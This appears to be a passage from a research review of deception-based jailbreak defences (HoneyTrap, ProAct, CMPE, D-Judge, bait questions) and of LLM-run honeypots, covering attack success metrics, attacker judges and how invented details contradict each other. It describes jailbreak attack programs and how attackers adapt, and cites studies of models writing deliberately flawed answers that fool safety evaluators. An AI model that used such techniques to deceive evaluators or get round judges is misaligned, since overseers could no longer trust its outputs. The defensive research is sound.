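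The mislead rate also counts replies that are not deceptive. Self-Reminder, one of the four alternatives, only adds a reminder to behave responsibly and is not designed to deceive, yet it "misled" the attacker in 21–32% of dialogues. Some replies that score 2 are probably just vague. The metric also does not measure whether an attacker would have believed the reply.

Li and colleagues checked their results with a different judge model, DeepSeek, and with human reviewers. HoneyTrap's mislead rate was 42% with DeepSeek as judge and 54% with the human reviewers, both well above the alternatives. With DeepSeek as judge, 7% of attacks succeeded against HoneyTrap and 2% against Self-Reminder. With the human reviewers, the figures were 6% and 5%. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate with every judge. Their data support the claim that HoneyTrap misleads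 attackers more often than a simple reminder does, but whether it also blocks more attacks is doubtful.

The third metric, attack resource consumption, is the average number of tokens the attacker uses in a session. In sessions of 5 to 20 turns with GPT-3.5 Turbo, attackers used 38.7–62.3% more tokens against HoneyTrap than against the other defences, and the gap widened as the sessions grew longer. Li and colleagues also claim that attackers had to use 19.8 times as many resources, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages. The adversarial dialogues came from a prepared dataset, so it is unclear whether a live attacker would have kept going.

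HoneyTrap's agents add 1.2–1.5 seconds to each interaction, which Li and colleagues present as a deliberate burden on the attacker. Over 20 turns, the delay adds up to 24–30 seconds, which might annoy a person but would hardly hinder a program that can run many sessions at once. The defence also burdens the operator, because the system handles about 20% fewer requests per second.

None of the three metrics measures whether the false answers agree with one another. The first two assess each reply separately, and the third counts tokens. If the Misdirection Controller describes a procedure with three stages at turn 4 and five stages at turn 9, both replies can score 2, and the dialogue counts as a success for the defence. This matters more for HoneyTrap than for ProAct because HoneyTrap is designed to keep the attacker talking, which gives its claims more chances to conflict.

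### Newer models

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones had replaced them by the time HoneyTrap appeared in January 2026. Members of the same group have since tested a similar four-agent design on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 3.2% and a misdirection rate of 34.1%. In this version, a coordinating agent chooses one of five actions at each turn (monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate) and records the action, the reply and the evidence so far. The evaluation again depends on a judge giving replies a score of 2, and does not test whether the replies are consistent.

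GoalPriority, a much simpler defence that instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, blocked attacks almost as well as this design. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against GoalPriority and 2.6% against the four agents. The gap was wider on DeepSeek-V3 (7.0% and 6.0%) and GPT-5 (3.0% and 1.1%). Unlike in the HoneyTrap tests, each turn in these tests was a separate jailbreak attempt, so the results do not cover attacks that hide their aim across many harmless-looking messages. Against the attacks tested, plain instructions stop nearly all attempts on newer models, so the main argument for misdirection is that it wastes the attacker's effort.

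### Bait questions

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, use deception to find out what a user wants. A gradual attack is hard to detect because each message could have come from an honest user. Their defender asks a question that an attacker is likely to answer differently from an honest user.

The protected model first writes its normal reply. A filter then rewrites any part that contains usable dangerous detail, keeping to the topic but removing steps, quantities and tools. A separate bait model, which Wu and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B, sorts the user's message into one of 13 sensitive topics and estimates which stage of a harmful project it fits, such as creating something or spreading it. The bait model then adds a follow-up question hinting that more is available. An attacker is more likely than someone with an innocent interest to follow the hint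 and ask for specifics. Another model judges the next message, and the system collects evidence over several turns before it intervenes.

The system defended successfully against 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. Wu and colleagues designed their measure to count both blocked attacks and honest requests that get through, but their test set contained no honest requests, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Their claim that the system preserves the experience of honest users therefore has no experimental support yet. They describe the work as "a very simple preprint" without large-scale measurements.

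The bait could also cause its own false alarms. A curious student who asks about the history of a poison might well accept an offer of more detail about how people made it.

### Honest users who receive false answers

The main objection to these defences is that detectors make mistakes, so a defender that lies to attackers will sometimes lie to honest people. Soosahabi and Namsani point out that blocking and misdirection act on the same false alarms, so switching from one to the other does not by itself affect more honest users. But a user who gets a refusal knows that the system hasn't helped and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while one who gets a believable false answer may act on it.

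The danger to honest users depends on the type of lie. ProAct might send them a string of emoji and claim that it contains instructions for a crime, which would be baffling but hard to act on. HoneyTrap's replies are more worrying because they look like expert help. For example, the system might mistake a nurse's question about the dangerous dose of a common drug for an attempt to harm someone. HoneyTrap's instructions limit the damage by calling for vague replies without usable detail, but an evasive answer in confident medical language could still be worse than a refusal.

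False alarms may be common compared with real attacks. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in software development, includes a test of two safety filters on 100 harmless requests that look unsafe. Llama Guard blocked 3% of them. Qwen3Guard caught more of the benchmark's deceptive requests but also blocked more of the harmless ones. If 3% of honest users triggered a false alarm and one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the system would deceive about 30 honest users for each attacker. Ordinary requests look less suspicious than the ones in that test, so the real rate should be lower. Even at 0.1%, the system would deceive about one honest user for each attacker.

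The benign tests of ProAct and HoneyTrap mostly don't check for this problem. Zhao and colleagues found that two models scored exactly the same with and without ProAct on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about things like format and word count. ProAct acts only when the model refuses, and a model has little reason to refuse such requests. The result shows that ordinary users would notice no difference, but it doesn't cover people who get a fake answer from ProAct because the model mistakenly refused their request.

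Li and colleagues took their 100 benign dialogues from general tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. With HoneyTrap running, the four models' average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.06 to 8.39. They conclude that the defence does not reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without it. They also do not report how many of the benign dialogues received a misleading reply, although their judge could have counted these replies. A more demanding test would use honest questions on dangerous-looking subjects, from people such as nurses, crime writers and security students.

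Collecting more evidence before lying would reduce the risk, as Wu and colleagues intend with their bait questions. *Burn After Writing* (lopes.id, 2026), by the security practitioner Joe Lopes, describes a decoy that went further, a fake internal AI assistant that appeared to have access to company passwords. It deflected direct requests, and the user had to invent a work-related reason over several turns before it gave out a fake password. Ordinary software held the passwords and released one only if the model had signalled that it would help and the user's message mentioned a work task. In an earlier version, Lopes had put realistic passwords in the model's instructions. The model once revealed them in reply to "good morning", which would have made it impossible to distinguish an attacker from someone who had found the tool by accident.

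Lopes argues that nobody builds such a pretext by accident. But one of his sample log entries, which the software classed as a leak to an attacker, begins with a user who has just joined a team and needs to set up a connection to a test system. A real new employee could have written the same message. Lopes abandoned the project because a fake password file that raises an alarm when opened gave him about the same detection at a fraction of the cost. The risk of mistaking an honest user for an attacker is lower with AI-run decoy servers than with public chatbots, because honest users rarely have a reason to connect to a decoy.

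## How much a believable false answer protects

Soosahabi and Namsani built a probability model to estimate how much a defender gains by lying to an attacker. The model compares two policies for responding when the defender's filter catches an attack. Under *detect-and-block*, the defender refuses, and under *detect-and-misdirect*, it gives a misleading answer.

In the model, the attacking program sends a batch of prompts each cycle, and the attacker's judge picks out the replies that look like successes. Someone then checks a few of these replies properly, which takes time. The cycle succeeds if the check finds at least one reply with real forbidden content.

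Four quantities determine the result:

- β_D is the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the defender's filter lets through.
- β_A is the judge's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the attacker's judge wrongly rejects.
- γ is the share of the defender's false answers that the judge accepts as successes.
- K is the number of candidates that the attacker can check in each cycle.

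Soosahabi and Namsani calculate the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would get harmful content out of the model if there were no filter.

### Why blocking fails in the worst case

Suppose both miss rates are 0.1 and the attacker sends 100 prompts. On average, the filter catches 90 harmful answers and misses 10. The judge accepts nine of those 10 and rejects all 90 refusals, which are easy to recognise. The attacker has nine candidates, all genuine, so they need to check only one.

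Each prompt produces a genuine candidate with probability β_D(1 − β_A), which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one genuine candidate in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.91ᴺ, which is 61% after 10 attempts and 99.99% after 100. A better filter only delays this. If it missed one harmful answer in 1,000, the attacker would still have a 95% chance of getting a genuine candidate after about 3,300 attempts.

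This calculation doesn't depend on the attacker learning from refusals. It only requires that the judge can tell a refusal from a success.

### Why misdirection caps success

If the defender sends false answers to the 90 prompts it caught and the judge accepts half of them (γ = 0.5), the attacker is left with 45 false answers and the nine genuine ones. An attacker who can check only one of these 54 candidates has a 9 in 54 chance of picking a genuine one, or about 0.17. Sending 1,000 prompts does not improve that chance, because about 90 of 540 candidates would be genuine, which is the same proportion.

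In general, the share of candidates that are genuine is

η = β_D(1 − β_A) / [β_D(1 − β_A) + γ(1 − β_D)]

and the chance that at least one of K checks finds a genuine candidate is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴷ. With K = 1, the cap in the example is 17%. With K = 5, it is 60%.

The cap depends heavily on the filter, because the defender can lie only in reply to attacks the filter catches. If the filter missed 30% of harmful answers instead of 10%, the cap for one check would rise from 17% to 44%.

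An attacker who checks one answer per cycle has a one-in-six chance of success in each cycle, and an 84% chance (1 − (5/6)¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent cycles. Misdirection therefore raises the number of checks needed per genuine answer from one to about six, but it does not stop an attacker who is willing to keep checking.

### The effect of follow-up questions

The model has no follow-up questions, because the attacker's judge scores each answer once. The following extension is an illustration, not a result from Soosahabi and Namsani's paper. Suppose the attacker asks ten questions about every accepted answer and discards it if the details are inconsistent. If a false answer has an independent 0.9 probability of surviving each question, about 35% of false answers survive all ten. The effective γ falls from 0.5 to 0.17, and the cap for one check rises from 17% to 36%.

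| Chance that a false answer survives each question | γ after ten questions | Cap on success (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 17% |
| 97% | 0.37 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 65% |

These figures hold β_A at 0.1, which assumes that genuine answers always survive questioning. That assumption matters little here, since the cap in the 90% row would only fall from 36% to 34% if a genuine answer survived each question 99% of the time. The consistency of the false answers matters much more. A defender that gives itself away on one question in five loses most of the protection within ten questions.

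### CMPE, a method for writing false answers

Soosahabi and Namsani tested the idea with a method called Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE). When the filter catches an attack, a small language model writes a reply in three parts:

1. It opens with a sentence or two in a willing tone.
2. Software takes the words of the attacker's prompt, adds some connecting words and shuffles them. The model expands the result into about 200 words of coherent text. The text keeps the vocabulary of the request but does not carry out the instruction.
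3. It ends with a detailed question that invites the attacker to continue.

Believable false answers exploit judges that respond more to tone and structure than to content. StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), scores whether an answer refuses, how convincing it is and how specific it is. The judge has to give the higher score when in doubt. Its reasoning has to mention any errors in the answer, but none of the three scores measures whether the answer is correct.

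The small model that writes the replies has had its refusals suppressed, because ordinary models often refuse to work with dangerous prompts. Simply telling this model to write safe, misleading answers worked badly. Judges often rated the answers irrelevant, and some of the high-scoring ones were actually harmful.

The closing question noticeably raised the judge's scores, but it also encourages the attacker to prolong the session. CMPE writes each reply from the current prompt alone, so a second false answer can contradict the first.

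To estimate γ, Soosahabi and Namsani showed six judges CMPE's answers to 500 harmful requests. The judges' average acceptance rates ranged from 43% to 98%. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that many defenders also use, accepted the most. The researchers then calculated the worst-case attack success rate for 30 pairings of a filter and an attacker's judge, with 100 attempts and one check. The rate was often near 1 with blocking, but at most 0.165 with CMPE.

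### Tests against three attack programs

The researchers also ran complete attacks with 50 harmful requests on two target models, the older chatbot Vicuna-13B and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals suppressed. Llama Guard 3 filtered the targets' answers and either blocked them or triggered CMPE. The attack programs were PAIR, GPTFuzz, which repeatedly alters prompt templates, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies. When an attack program reported a success, two other AI models checked it, and a person settled their disagreements. The researchers checked CMPE's own replies only for harmful content and found none.

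| Attack program | Target | Blocking: claimed successes | Blocking: genuine | CMPE: claimed successes | CMPE: genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3, no refusals | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR | Llama 3, no refusals | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3, no refusals | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

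GPTFuzz and PAIR mostly stopped early because they counted false answers as successes. GPTFuzz ran for 34–38 iterations on average against blocking but only 6–7 against CMPE. By contrast, 45 of AutoDAN-Turbo's 50 runs on Vicuna used up their budget without recording a success. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the false answers distorted the scores AutoDAN-Turbo uses to choose strategies. But 44 runs also failed under blocking, so CMPE may have had little to do with these failures.

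Each test used only 50 requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The fall from 10 to 0 is too large to be chance, but AutoDAN-Turbo's fall from 3 to 0 on Vicuna could be. The programs also stopped at the first answer they counted as a success, so the tests do not show what would happen if an attacker found that answer useless and restarted the program.

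### Attackers who adapt their judge

An attacker who suspects misdirection can use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani simulated this with a vote among their six judges. The most lenient voting rule accepted 71% of the false answers and rejected 3% of the genuine ones. The strictest accepted 8% of the false answers but rejected 18% of the genuine ones.

Their figures favour the strict attacker, although they describe this as a trade-off. With a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers, the stricter rule raises the cap from 7% to 35% for one check and from 29% to 88% for five. But the attacker has to send about 18% more prompts to get the same number of genuine candidates, and pay for six judges.

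Another test used an adapted version of PAIR against Vicuna. Its judge allowed for the possibility that the target would return cooperative-looking but useless answers, and a success counted only if at least two of three repeated replies passed. Genuine successes rose from 0 to 2 in 50, compared with 5 under blocking, though the difference between 2 and 5 could easily be due to chance. Of the 37 successes that the adapted program reported, 35 were false.

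Better judges exist, but a judge that does well on ordinary failures may still accept deliberate fakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best and wrongly accepted only 3.9–5.8% of failed attacks. StrongREJECT came second, but it accepted 63% or 74% of CMPE's answers, depending on which model applied the rubric. Soosahabi and Namsani did not test CMPE against JADES.

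Defenders can also improve their fakes. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers told more than 80 models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. Models well below the frontier could consistently fool the judges, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. Classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected the dishonesty, but an attacker who sees only the text cannot use them.

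*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of adaptive attackers, though its defence does not fabricate answers. It trains a model to reword each answer so that its meaning stays the same but a judge rates it as more harmful. The attacking program then treats harmless replies as progress and refines the wrong prompts. Across five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, the average success rate fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. ProAct, which ends the search with a fake answer, reduced it only to 42.4%. *D-Judge* counted successes from GPT-4o's original answers, so a fooled judge could not distort the results.

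They then tried two adaptations with X-Teaming, the attack that had done best against D-Judge. Telling the judge about the rewording hardly helped the attack, which succeeded 17% of the time. Letting the program continue after an apparent success raised the rate to 30.8%, compared with 73% for an undefended model. Early stopping accounts for part of the protection but not all of it. D-Judge also has no false story to keep consistent, so it is less exposed to follow-up questions than CMPE.

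### Assumptions behind the bounds

The calculations assume that the filter and the attacker's judge make mistakes independently, but they may miss the same answers. When Soosahabi and Namsani used Llama Guard as both filter and judge, the estimated worst case for blocking was 0.001 instead of nearly 1, because the judge rejected the harmful answers that the filter had let through.

The simple formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Soosahabi and Namsani prove that the probability of success still approaches 1 if that chance varies but never drops below some fixed level above zero. Real requests differ in difficulty, and some may never work. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies attacks that send many versions of one prompt and notes that averaging over prompts with different success rates gives a power law or something close to it. Success then rises much more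 slowly than the simple formula predicts.

Actual attacks on protected models succeed far less often than the worst case for blocking, which Soosahabi and Namsani's simulation put at a success rate of about 0.95 for 100 attempts with Llama Guard as the filter and GPTFuzz's judge. In the full test, GPTFuzz succeeded on 20% of requests with up to 50 attempts each. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with up to 96 prompts per request, and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded. He also used a three-step attack called TAP on Claude Fable 5.1, and over half of its apparent successes came at the first step. With a constant chance of success, each step would have contributed about a third, so the chance seems to fall once the attack has succeeded on the easy requests.

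Franco's results also suggest that attackers already waste many checks on false successes, even without a misdirection system. Against Opus 4.8, a panel of five AI judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that PAIR's own scorer had flagged, close to the 17% in the worked example. For other combinations of attack and model, the panel confirmed up to 93.8%. The gain from misdirection over blocking is therefore probably smaller than the worst-case comparison implies, and it varies a lot with the attack.

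Errors by the attacker's judge can also help the defender. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that three language-model judges recognised only 6–65% of harmful answers, so β_A can be far higher than 0.1. An attacker with such a judge needs more attempts under either policy.

Soosahabi and Namsani, who produced both the model and the tests of CMPE, work at Keysight Technologies, which sells testing equipment. They have published their code, so others can repeat the tests. They did not study how misdirection affects honest users or how false successes carry over from one cycle to the next, though they think this carry-over might strengthen the defence.

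Misdirection adds no protection when an attacker arrives with a prompt that already works. If the attacker checks the reply directly, the attack succeeds whenever the prompt gets past the filter, and with β_D = 0.1 that chance is 10% under both policies. Gong and colleagues likewise expect D-Judge to fail against prompts that attackers have perfected on other models.

Soosahabi and Namsani also exclude attacks whose results are easy to check. An attacker who obtains a password can try to log in with it, and one who wants an AI agent to send them a file can see whether it arrives. These attackers don't need a judge, and a false answer fools them only until they test it.

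## How invented details come to contradict each other

A false answer protects a defender only as long as follow-up questions don't expose it. A real server's answers are consistent because they all describe the same machine. A language model imitating a server has no real machine behind its answers, so it can give a plausible answer that contradicts an earlier one.

### Plausible answers without a fixed world

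*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the game of 20 questions to explain the problem. A human player picks one object and answers every question about that object. A language model never commits to one. It makes up each answer to fit the answers so far, and at any point many objects still fit. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that matches everything it has said. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object.

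A model's answer at the end of a conversation is therefore weak evidence of what came before. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a game in which the model must keep a number secret. If it later says that the number was 7, the question has added text to the context, and the 7 may have arisen only then. A researcher can test this by removing all randomness from the model's replies up to the final question, so that every game is identical, and allowing randomness only in the last reply. If the number varies between games, the earlier conversation had not fixed it.

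Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, a host picks a secret word and a player guesses its letters. Suppose the guesses so far leave both BAKE and CAKE possible, and the player tries C. The host must say no if the word is BAKE and fill in the first letter if it is CAKE. A model that receives only the public conversation receives the same text in both cases, so it gives each reply the same probability whichever word is secret, and it cannot be reliably right in both. It can announce the word, which ends the game, or leave the word undecided, in which case its answers are not based on a fixed word. Hidden reasoning does not solve this in a standard chat, because the software discards the reasoning after each turn.

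They also tested four open-weight models, both as Hangman hosts and as patients with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether one particular candidate was the secret, either the revealed one or one of four alternatives that fitted the conversation equally well. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. Given only the public conversation, the models passed in 2–26% of games. Answering by coin toss for each of the five candidates would pass about 3% of the time, so the lowest scores are no better than guessing. Pass rates rose as high as 100% when the models could carry private notes from turn to turn, although one model stayed at 20% or below in the medical task.

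This test is harsher than a single session with a decoy. An attacker in one session sees only one branch, and the decoy's answers become part of the context. A decoy can safely invent its disk size when asked, as long as later answers agree with it. Contradictions within a session arise when the model no longer receives an earlier claim, overlooks it, or fails to work out what follows from it.

### Four types of error in shell honeypots

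Guan, Cao and Zhu, in *HoneyLLM* (2024), recorded attacks on real machines and then sent the same commands to language models with instructions to imitate a command line. They sorted the models' errors into four types:

- *Unknown command*: the model reports that a valid command does not exist. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this with a common download tool.
- *Incorrect response format*: the model ignores an option in the command and lays out the result wrongly.
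- *Clearly incorrect content*: the reply contains unrealistic details. GPT-3.5 Turbo listed folders such as "Music" and "Pictures" where Guan and colleagues expected the top-level folders of a Linux system.
- *Inconsistent response*: the reply conflicts with earlier ones. In one session, the model accepted a command to download a file and another to make it executable, then reported that the file did not exist.

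Inconsistent responses were the most common of the four types. The other three are visible in a single reply, and Guan and colleagues could mostly prevent them by putting examples of real output in the prompt.

The types overlap, because later answers often have to be consistent with a model's earlier wrong answer. If a decoy responds that it has no download tool, it will contradict itself if it later lists that tool among its installed programs. A "Music" folder is normal in a user's home folder on a desktop Linux machine, so whether it counts as an error depends on the kind of machine the decoy's earlier answers described.

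### The same question asked twice

The decoy in *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* imitates a staff directory and keeps no history, so it can contradict itself as soon as an attacker repeats a query. One reason is that a model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely candidates. The decoy also has an automatic mode, in which the model infers the organisation from the request. If the request mentioned a domain ending in ".es", the model tended to invent Spanish names. Two differently worded requests about the same organisation could therefore produce different staff. Searches were also incomplete, with an average completeness score of 81%, because the model left out some entries. If it leaves out different entries each time, an employee can appear in one search and be missing from an identical one.

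The developers did not measure how often answers to repeated queries contradict each other. Their decoy scored almost 99% overall on 65 test requests, but the test scored each request and reply separately, based on the format, the type of operation and the number of entries. A directory whose staff changed with every search could have scored just as well.

Removing the randomness would help when an attacker repeats a query exactly, because the same text would then normally produce the same reply. It would do little to prevent contradictions when an attacker looks up the same employee by name and later by email address. If the decoy keeps its history, even an identical query has a longer context the second time, so the reply may still differ.

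### Details that drop out of the context

Keeping the history works only while the relevant part stays in the context. Guan and colleagues estimated that a typical shell session takes under 10,000 tokens, so a long one could overflow the 8,000-token context window of Llama 2, one of the models they tested. The other models had larger windows, but long histories cost money, and Bridges and colleagues describe several decoys that deliberately shorten them, for example by removing commands that do not affect later ones.

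HoneyLLM, built by Guan and colleagues, prompts the language model to judge whether each command may have changed the system. If the answer is yes, the software stores the command and the reply. Otherwise it stores neither.

This rule suits a real server better than a simulated one. Listing a folder changes nothing on a real machine, but on a model-run decoy, the model invents the files' names and sizes when it lists them. If the software drops the listing that shows the 2 GB backup file, the next listing can show a backup of a different size, or none. HoneyLLM's question to the model also mentions effects on later replies, so the model may keep some listings, depending on its judgement each time.

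A model can also miss a detail that is still in its context. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) sorted the wrong answers in long customer-service conversations by cause. Failure to recall an earlier turn accounted for 23.5% of wrong answers in 8-turn conversations and 35.9% in 32-turn ones. The share caused by recalling the wrong turn rose from 15.0% to 19.2%, which the paper attributes to similar items recurring in long logs. A decoy that has listed three backup files could mix them up in the same way.

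These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, so they would rise if other kinds of error became rarer, even if recall stayed equally good. At both lengths, the largest group of errors (56.1% at 8 turns and 38.8% at 32) occurred when the model had recalled the right information or didn't need to recall any.

### Changes that leave no trace in the text

Some of the most important events in a session produce no output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file called report.txt. The command may print nothing, yet an attempt to read the file many turns later should return a missing-file error. The model has to infer from the command alone that the file is gone, and take that into account when the file is read. If it answers wrongly, the error becomes part of the session history, and later answers may build on it.

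After an attacker moves to another folder, a language-model decoy may also later report the wrong current folder. *SBASH* (2025), which compares ways of building shell honeypots, lists this among the known weaknesses of such decoys.

Nearly all of Guan and colleagues' models answered commands for deleting files, changing folders, changing permissions and stopping programs with 100% accuracy. On a real system these commands usually print nothing when they succeed, so the correct reply is easy to produce. The difficulty comes later, when the correct reply to another command depends on the change.

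In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) separated remembering a system's state from updating it correctly. They gave seven models everything needed to predict the result of an action in a simulated application: the current data, the action and the program code behind it. The models had to write the application's reply and list every change to the data.

All seven models got the data right 97–100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but their accuracy dropped steeply when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new data exactly right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven or more. Yet with three to six changes, its visible reply was exactly right 76.5% of the time. An attacker would usually have received a correct reply even though the simulator's underlying data was wrong, and the mistake would have surfaced only in a later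 answer.

The test counted one wrong value among several as a failure, and some values, such as clock times, could not always be worked out from the information supplied. The main results also come from models running without extended reasoning, and the applications were business databases rather than command lines. But the models were given the full current state, so poor memory cannot explain the drop.

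Games are a similar case. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that about 10% of language models' moves were invalid and that their play got worse as a game went on. The paper takes this as confirmation that the models continue the pattern of the conversation without consulting a maintained record of the board. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, since a model could track the board correctly and still misapply a rule.

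### Sizes, counts and dates

Many facts about a computer follow from other facts; for example, the disk space in use follows from the sizes of the files. A language model writes a file's size and the space in use as separate pieces of text, so they may not agree. Liu and colleagues call such a contradiction within one reply a logical inconsistency. Contradictions between replies are harder to avoid because the model first has to find the number it gave earlier.

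One action can also affect several of these facts. If the attacker deletes the 2 GB backup, the file should disappear from the listing, the free space should normally grow by 2 GB, and the folder's modification time should change. A command that causes three changes falls in the range where DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new data right only 8.5% of the time.

Dates are difficult because a language model has no clock. The LDAP developers cite a 2024 experiment by Weber, Feger and Pilgermann, which used GPT-3.5 as an SSH server and found that language models struggle to give the current date and time accurately. HoneyLLM sends the model a description of the server, including the time, with each command. If the software wrote that time once and never updated it, the decoy would keep reporting the same time, or the model would have to guess how long the attacker had been connected.

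### Separate runs that invent different systems

Invented details can also contradict each other between sessions if an attacker connects twice. According to *Honeyval*, the model fills in any detail that the operator's description leaves out, so two runs with the same description may show very different folders and installed programs. Many earlier evaluations only instructed the model to imitate a Linux command line, which left it to invent almost every detail.

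*Honeyval* describes this as a problem for researchers, who cannot easily compare runs when each one takes place on a different imaginary machine. For an operator, it means that one supposed server has several histories. In the Hangman branches, the models gave incompatible answers even after four identical turns, and two sessions that start from scratch have even less in common.

To solve this, the developers based each decoy on one of 16 written specifications of web applications. Each specification defines which requests the server accepts and what a reply looks like, but not necessarily which customers are in the database or what they ordered. Those records could therefore still differ between runs unless the operator supplies them.

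### How the risk grows with the session

A decoy is more likely to contradict itself in a longer session. As a rough estimate, suppose that each answer depends on something the decoy said earlier and has an independent 2% chance of conflicting with it. The chance of at least one conflict is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, in a session of 20 such answers, and 87% in a session of 100.

A constant 2% may understate the decoy's risk of contradicting itself, because later answers have more earlier claims to match. The last column of the table shows the results if every pair instead has a 0.2% chance of conflict. Both sets of figures are illustrative, not measured.

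| Dependent answers | Pairs | At least one conflict, 2% per answer | At least one conflict, 0.2% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 64% | 91% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 87% | over 99.9% |

The assumptions give nearly the same result at 20 answers but increasingly different results in longer sessions, so tests on short sessions cannot show which is more accurate.

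There appear to be no published measurements of how often decoys contradict themselves at different session lengths. The closest is a study by Guan and colleagues, which replayed 50 attack sessions and counted a session as a failure at the first error of any type. With GPT-4o and their improved prompts, 90.2% of sessions succeeded on average, but only around 80% of the longest ones did. If the longest sessions had ten commands each, the error rate would be about 2% per command, and if they had 20, about 1%. The illustrative 2% is therefore plausible for a model from 2024, although the study's count includes errors other than contradictions and long sessions were rare.

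Most attackers leave before the higher figures matter. When Guan and colleagues put HoneyLLM on the internet for three weeks, the average session with GPT-4o lasted 5.83 commands, excluding simple scanning scripts. AI agents stay longer, sending the model-run decoys an average of 78.5 requests in the *Honeyval* tests. If every answer carried the 2% risk, about 80% of sessions that long would contain a conflict.

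The risk of contradiction in each answer also depends on the decoy's design. *LLMHoney* reports that a decoy that tracked files and users outside the model gave replies consistent with that record in the developer's own tests.

The number of turns may not be the best measure of length. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations with AI systems, found no meaningful link between the number of turns and the scores, but the systems became clearly less consistent with their own earlier statements as the total length of the user's speech increased. Those conversations were short by the standards of current models, and speech may differ from typed commands. If the pattern carries over to decoy servers, one command that prints a very long file could harm consistency more than several that each print a single line.

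## How attackers notice the contradictions

A contradiction harms a decoy only if an attacker notices it and takes it as a sign of deception rather than an ordinary fault. Attackers also recognise decoys by other signs, some visible within seconds. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a decoy contradicts itself, unless the attackers also explained how they recognised it.

### Four detection vectors

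Bridges and colleagues reviewed methods, some about 20 years old, for recognising honeypots and sorted them into four groups they call detection vectors. The table summarises the groups and how far a language model can help the defender with each.

| Detection vector | What gives the decoy away | What a language model improves | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents and network posture | The machine's claimed identity does not match what the attacker can observe | Varied, believable files and users | Open ports and low-level network signatures |
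| Outputs and behaviour | Replies are unrealistic or arrive at the wrong speed | Replies that fit the command and vary a little | Realistic timing and displays that update live |
| Functional limits | No real system stands behind the replies | Messages that report success | Real network traffic, files and running programs |
| Feature synthesis | Many signs together, often weighed by machine learning | Fewer fixed patterns to match | Combined signs still make the attacker more confident |

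Bridges and colleagues list answers that conflict with the session's history under "contents", but contradictions can also fall under their other headings. A clock that shows the same time an hour later is a fault of behaviour, while a saved program that has vanished when the attacker tries to run it results from a functional limit.

Combining a system's features to judge whether it is a honeypot no longer requires a specially trained classifier. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, a tool that uses a language model to judge how realistic a honeypot is. They found that attempts to download and use files often exposed the honeypots, and they conclude that AI attackers could identify honeypots automatically in the same way.

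### Clues that need no long session

Default settings can expose a conventional decoy in a single reply, but they are easy to change. Studies of Cowrie, one such decoy, found that changing its greeting messages, file system and network services made it significantly harder to recognise.

Response timing can also reveal a decoy early. Researchers identified Honeyd, an early program for simulating networks of machines, by its network delays, which could differ from those of real systems by a factor of ten. Language models have made timing a problem again. In the *Honeyval* tests, the median reply took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the model. Bridges and colleagues mention a decoy called OHRA whose replies were unrealistically slow at some times and unusually fast at others.

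An attacker may discover a decoy's limits as soon as they try to do something useful with it. In 2004, a researcher found spammers using software that tested whether a suspected decoy actually passed on network traffic or only reported doing so.

Keeping better track of invented details would not remove any of these clues, because a decoy can be perfectly consistent and still reply too slowly or fail to download a file.

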